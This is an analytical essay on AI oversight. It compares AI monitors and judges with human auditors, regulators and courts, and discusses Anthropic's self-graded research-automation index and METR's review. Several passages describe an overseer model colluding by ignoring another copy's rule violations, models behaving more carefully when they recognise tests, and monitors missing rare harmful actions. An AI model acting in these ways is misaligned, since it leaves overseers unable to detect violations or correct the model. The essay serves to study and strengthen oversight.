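Nobody can bribe an AI overseer with money or a job, which gives it a clear advantage over human overseers. The KPMG leak depended on both ambition and resentment over a missed promotion, and an AI overseer has neither. Collusion is still possible if the overseer and the system it checks have learned to pursue the same goal. For example, if training taught two copies of a model to put finishing a task above following the rules, the copy acting as overseer could ignore the other's violations without being bribed.

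Insiders exposed the KPMG leak, and employees at AI companies could expose similar misconduct as long as they see enough of the work. An AI agent can also report a problem if its developer has trained it to. But copies of a model are a poor substitute for a large staff. If 100 employees know about a fraud and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. If 100 copies of one model have the same disposition and see the same facts, they may all report it or all stay silent, so the chance of a report could be close to 2%.

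Companies can partly make up for this by keeping records. Investigators can read the full log of an AI agent's actions if they have a reason to open that particular log, whereas the PCAOB's inspectors had no way to see that KPMG's partners had been secretly revising their files.

### Events, ability and time

Some AI errors come to light much faster than a bad audit does through a bankruptcy. A program with an obvious bug, for example, fails as soon as someone runs it. Experience is less help in catching an overseer's mistake when the overseer has approved a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances. A year without trouble may then be as little evidence of safety as a year without defaults on AAA securities during a housing boom. If the rare misbehavior is dangerous enough, society also can't safely wait for it to reveal the mistake.

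Human overseers are usually about as able as the people they check. Accounting firms hire PCAOB inspectors, for example, and trial judges become appeals judges. Many designs for AI oversight deliberately use a weaker overseer, because people trust the most capable model least. Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded another by comparing their answers, it gave too much credit to weaker models that shared its mistakes. It gave too little to stronger models, because it marked their right answers wrong wherever its own were wrong. Training a model to satisfy such a judge could teach it to imitate the judge's mistakes.

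There is some evidence that this need not happen. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones. The smaller models were 79.2% accurate, and training raised the larger models' accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%. The larger models improved most where the two models had made different mistakes. However, the smaller models had been trained specifically for the task and were more accurate at the start, so they were less like weak overseers than their size suggests.

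Removing a faulty overseer can also take too long. The Department of Education took more than six years to finally remove ACICS, and most of its colleges had left by then. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research by August 2026, up from under 1% six months earlier. The Decoder reports that human code review is already the bottleneck there. If people take months to establish that an overseer is faulty, several later models may already have learned from its judgments.

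Engels and colleagues calculate the chance that oversight never fails across *n* generations of models as (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the probability of failure in each generation. With a 10% risk each time, the chance falls below half after seven generations. This calculation matters only if a single failure can't be undone. Human institutions have generally been able to try again after a failure, as when Congress replaced peer review of auditors with the PCAOB after Enron. Developers could preserve that ability by ensuring they can withdraw a faulty model and check everything it approved.

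### A last word that people accept

People obey a final court partly because they accept how its judges were chosen. An AI overseer has no such standing of its own, but a company might still leave its decisions in place because nobody has time to review them. At Anthropic, people see about one in 2,000 of the transcripts that the second monitor flags, and for nearly all the rest, an automated system in effect makes the final decision.

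That may be reasonable for minor cases, but people should check how well the filter works. Staff could reread a random sample of the transcripts that the automated review dismissed, as outsiders could do with complaints that the Integrity Committee set aside. If even 1% of 100,000 weekly transcripts were serious cases, there would be 1,000 of them a week.

Adding more layers of AI cannot resolve disagreements about values. On another set of cases, from a safety dataset, Hossain and colleagues' three leading judges agreed with the reference labels only 71% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from the judges' errors, and some from different views of what counts as a safe answer. Where views differ, people who can be held accountable for the choice should decide between them.

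Recursive designs give people a formal role. In recursive reward modeling, people provide feedback throughout, and in debate they choose the winner. In nested oversight, they may choose only the first trusted model and then rely on each model to approve the next. Human authority is weakest at the top, where the models are most capable. In courts, by contrast, the most carefully chosen people hear the last appeal.

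### What AI overseers do better

AI overseers have large advantages over human ones. They can check every case, as Anthropic's monitor does on the company's main platform, while PCAOB inspectors see only a sample of a large firm's audits. The monitor also checks actions before they happen, whereas human inspectors mostly arrive after the accounts are published or the waste has been discharged into a river.

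Full coverage removes sampling uncertainty and prevents agents from tidying up only the few files they expect an inspector to choose. But a monitor that fails to recognize some kind of harmful action will still let it through every time, and its clean record may make people more confident than a small unbiased sample would.

Developers can also test AI overseers much more thoroughly than anyone tests auditors. They can plant flaws, as airport security does with images of bombs, and do so thousands of times at little cost. The results would show which flaws every layer misses, so a developer could measure how many misses are shared instead of assuming that half are. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the judges' shared mistakes and choose how to combine their votes. When they tried their method of choosing on eight other datasets, it selected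 a plain majority vote each time, so it neither improved the results nor made them worse.

Someone has to think of the flaws to plant in the tests. If AI systems write the tests, they may leave out the same problems that the AI overseers overlook. The tests are also misleading if a model can tell them from real cases and is more careful during them.

Exact copying makes test results more useful. An honest auditor may become lazy or greedy after passing an exam, but a developer can deploy the same version of a model that passed the test. The developer can also correct a known fault in every copy at once, whereas the PCAOB has to persuade one firm at a time. But every copy also shares any fault nobody has found, so using a second copy for a back-check would catch little more than careless slips. Even retraining gives limited independence. Hossain and colleagues found that a second judge trained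 in the same way, but from a different random starting point, was worth only about a tenth of an independent judge.

These strengths should make AI overseers good at finding known kinds of flaws in large amounts of work, where someone can establish the right answer and test the overseers against it. They deserve much less trust on questions where no one can establish the right answer and they are likely to make the same errors.

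### Claude rates its own share of the work

Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26% of its AI research. The estimate comes from an index in which AI did part of the work and also judged how much it had done. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way for the public to follow how far AI is building its own successors.

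IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its AI research and development. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude grader assigned each a level of automation. The levels run from AL0, with no AI, to AL5, where AI works without any person. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

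Distinguishing AL3 from AL4 takes judgment, and a lot of the work lies near the line between them. More than 90% of the work was graded AL3 or above, so at least 64% was graded AL3. If the grader wrongly moved one in ten AL3 tasks up to AL4, the true share for "leads" would be about 19%. The grader might equally have been too strict. The rise since February is harder to attribute to the grader, because a grader that regularly rounded up would probably have put February's figure above 1% too.

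Separating the grader from the model that studied the work is sensible, but the two are likely to share many errors. If the records exaggerate what Claude did, for example because Claude wrote most of them, both may overestimate its contribution. No event like a bankruptcy or default will reveal the true percentage either. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

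A back-check would take fairly few resources. Outsiders could choose 200 tasks at random, interview the staff involved and rate each task without seeing Claude's rating. If the true share were 26%, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, small enough to expose a badly biased grader. Anthropic says its planned embedded evaluators will monitor measurements like these.

In a related review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used extensive confidential data to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. The agreement did let METR disclose that there were redactions and describe which important evidence was missing.

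METR's human reviewers only partly endorsed the company's view. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers cannot settle this without the redacted evidence. A second outside evaluator with the same access as METR could at least test METR's interpretation, and would add most if it did not begin by asking Claude.
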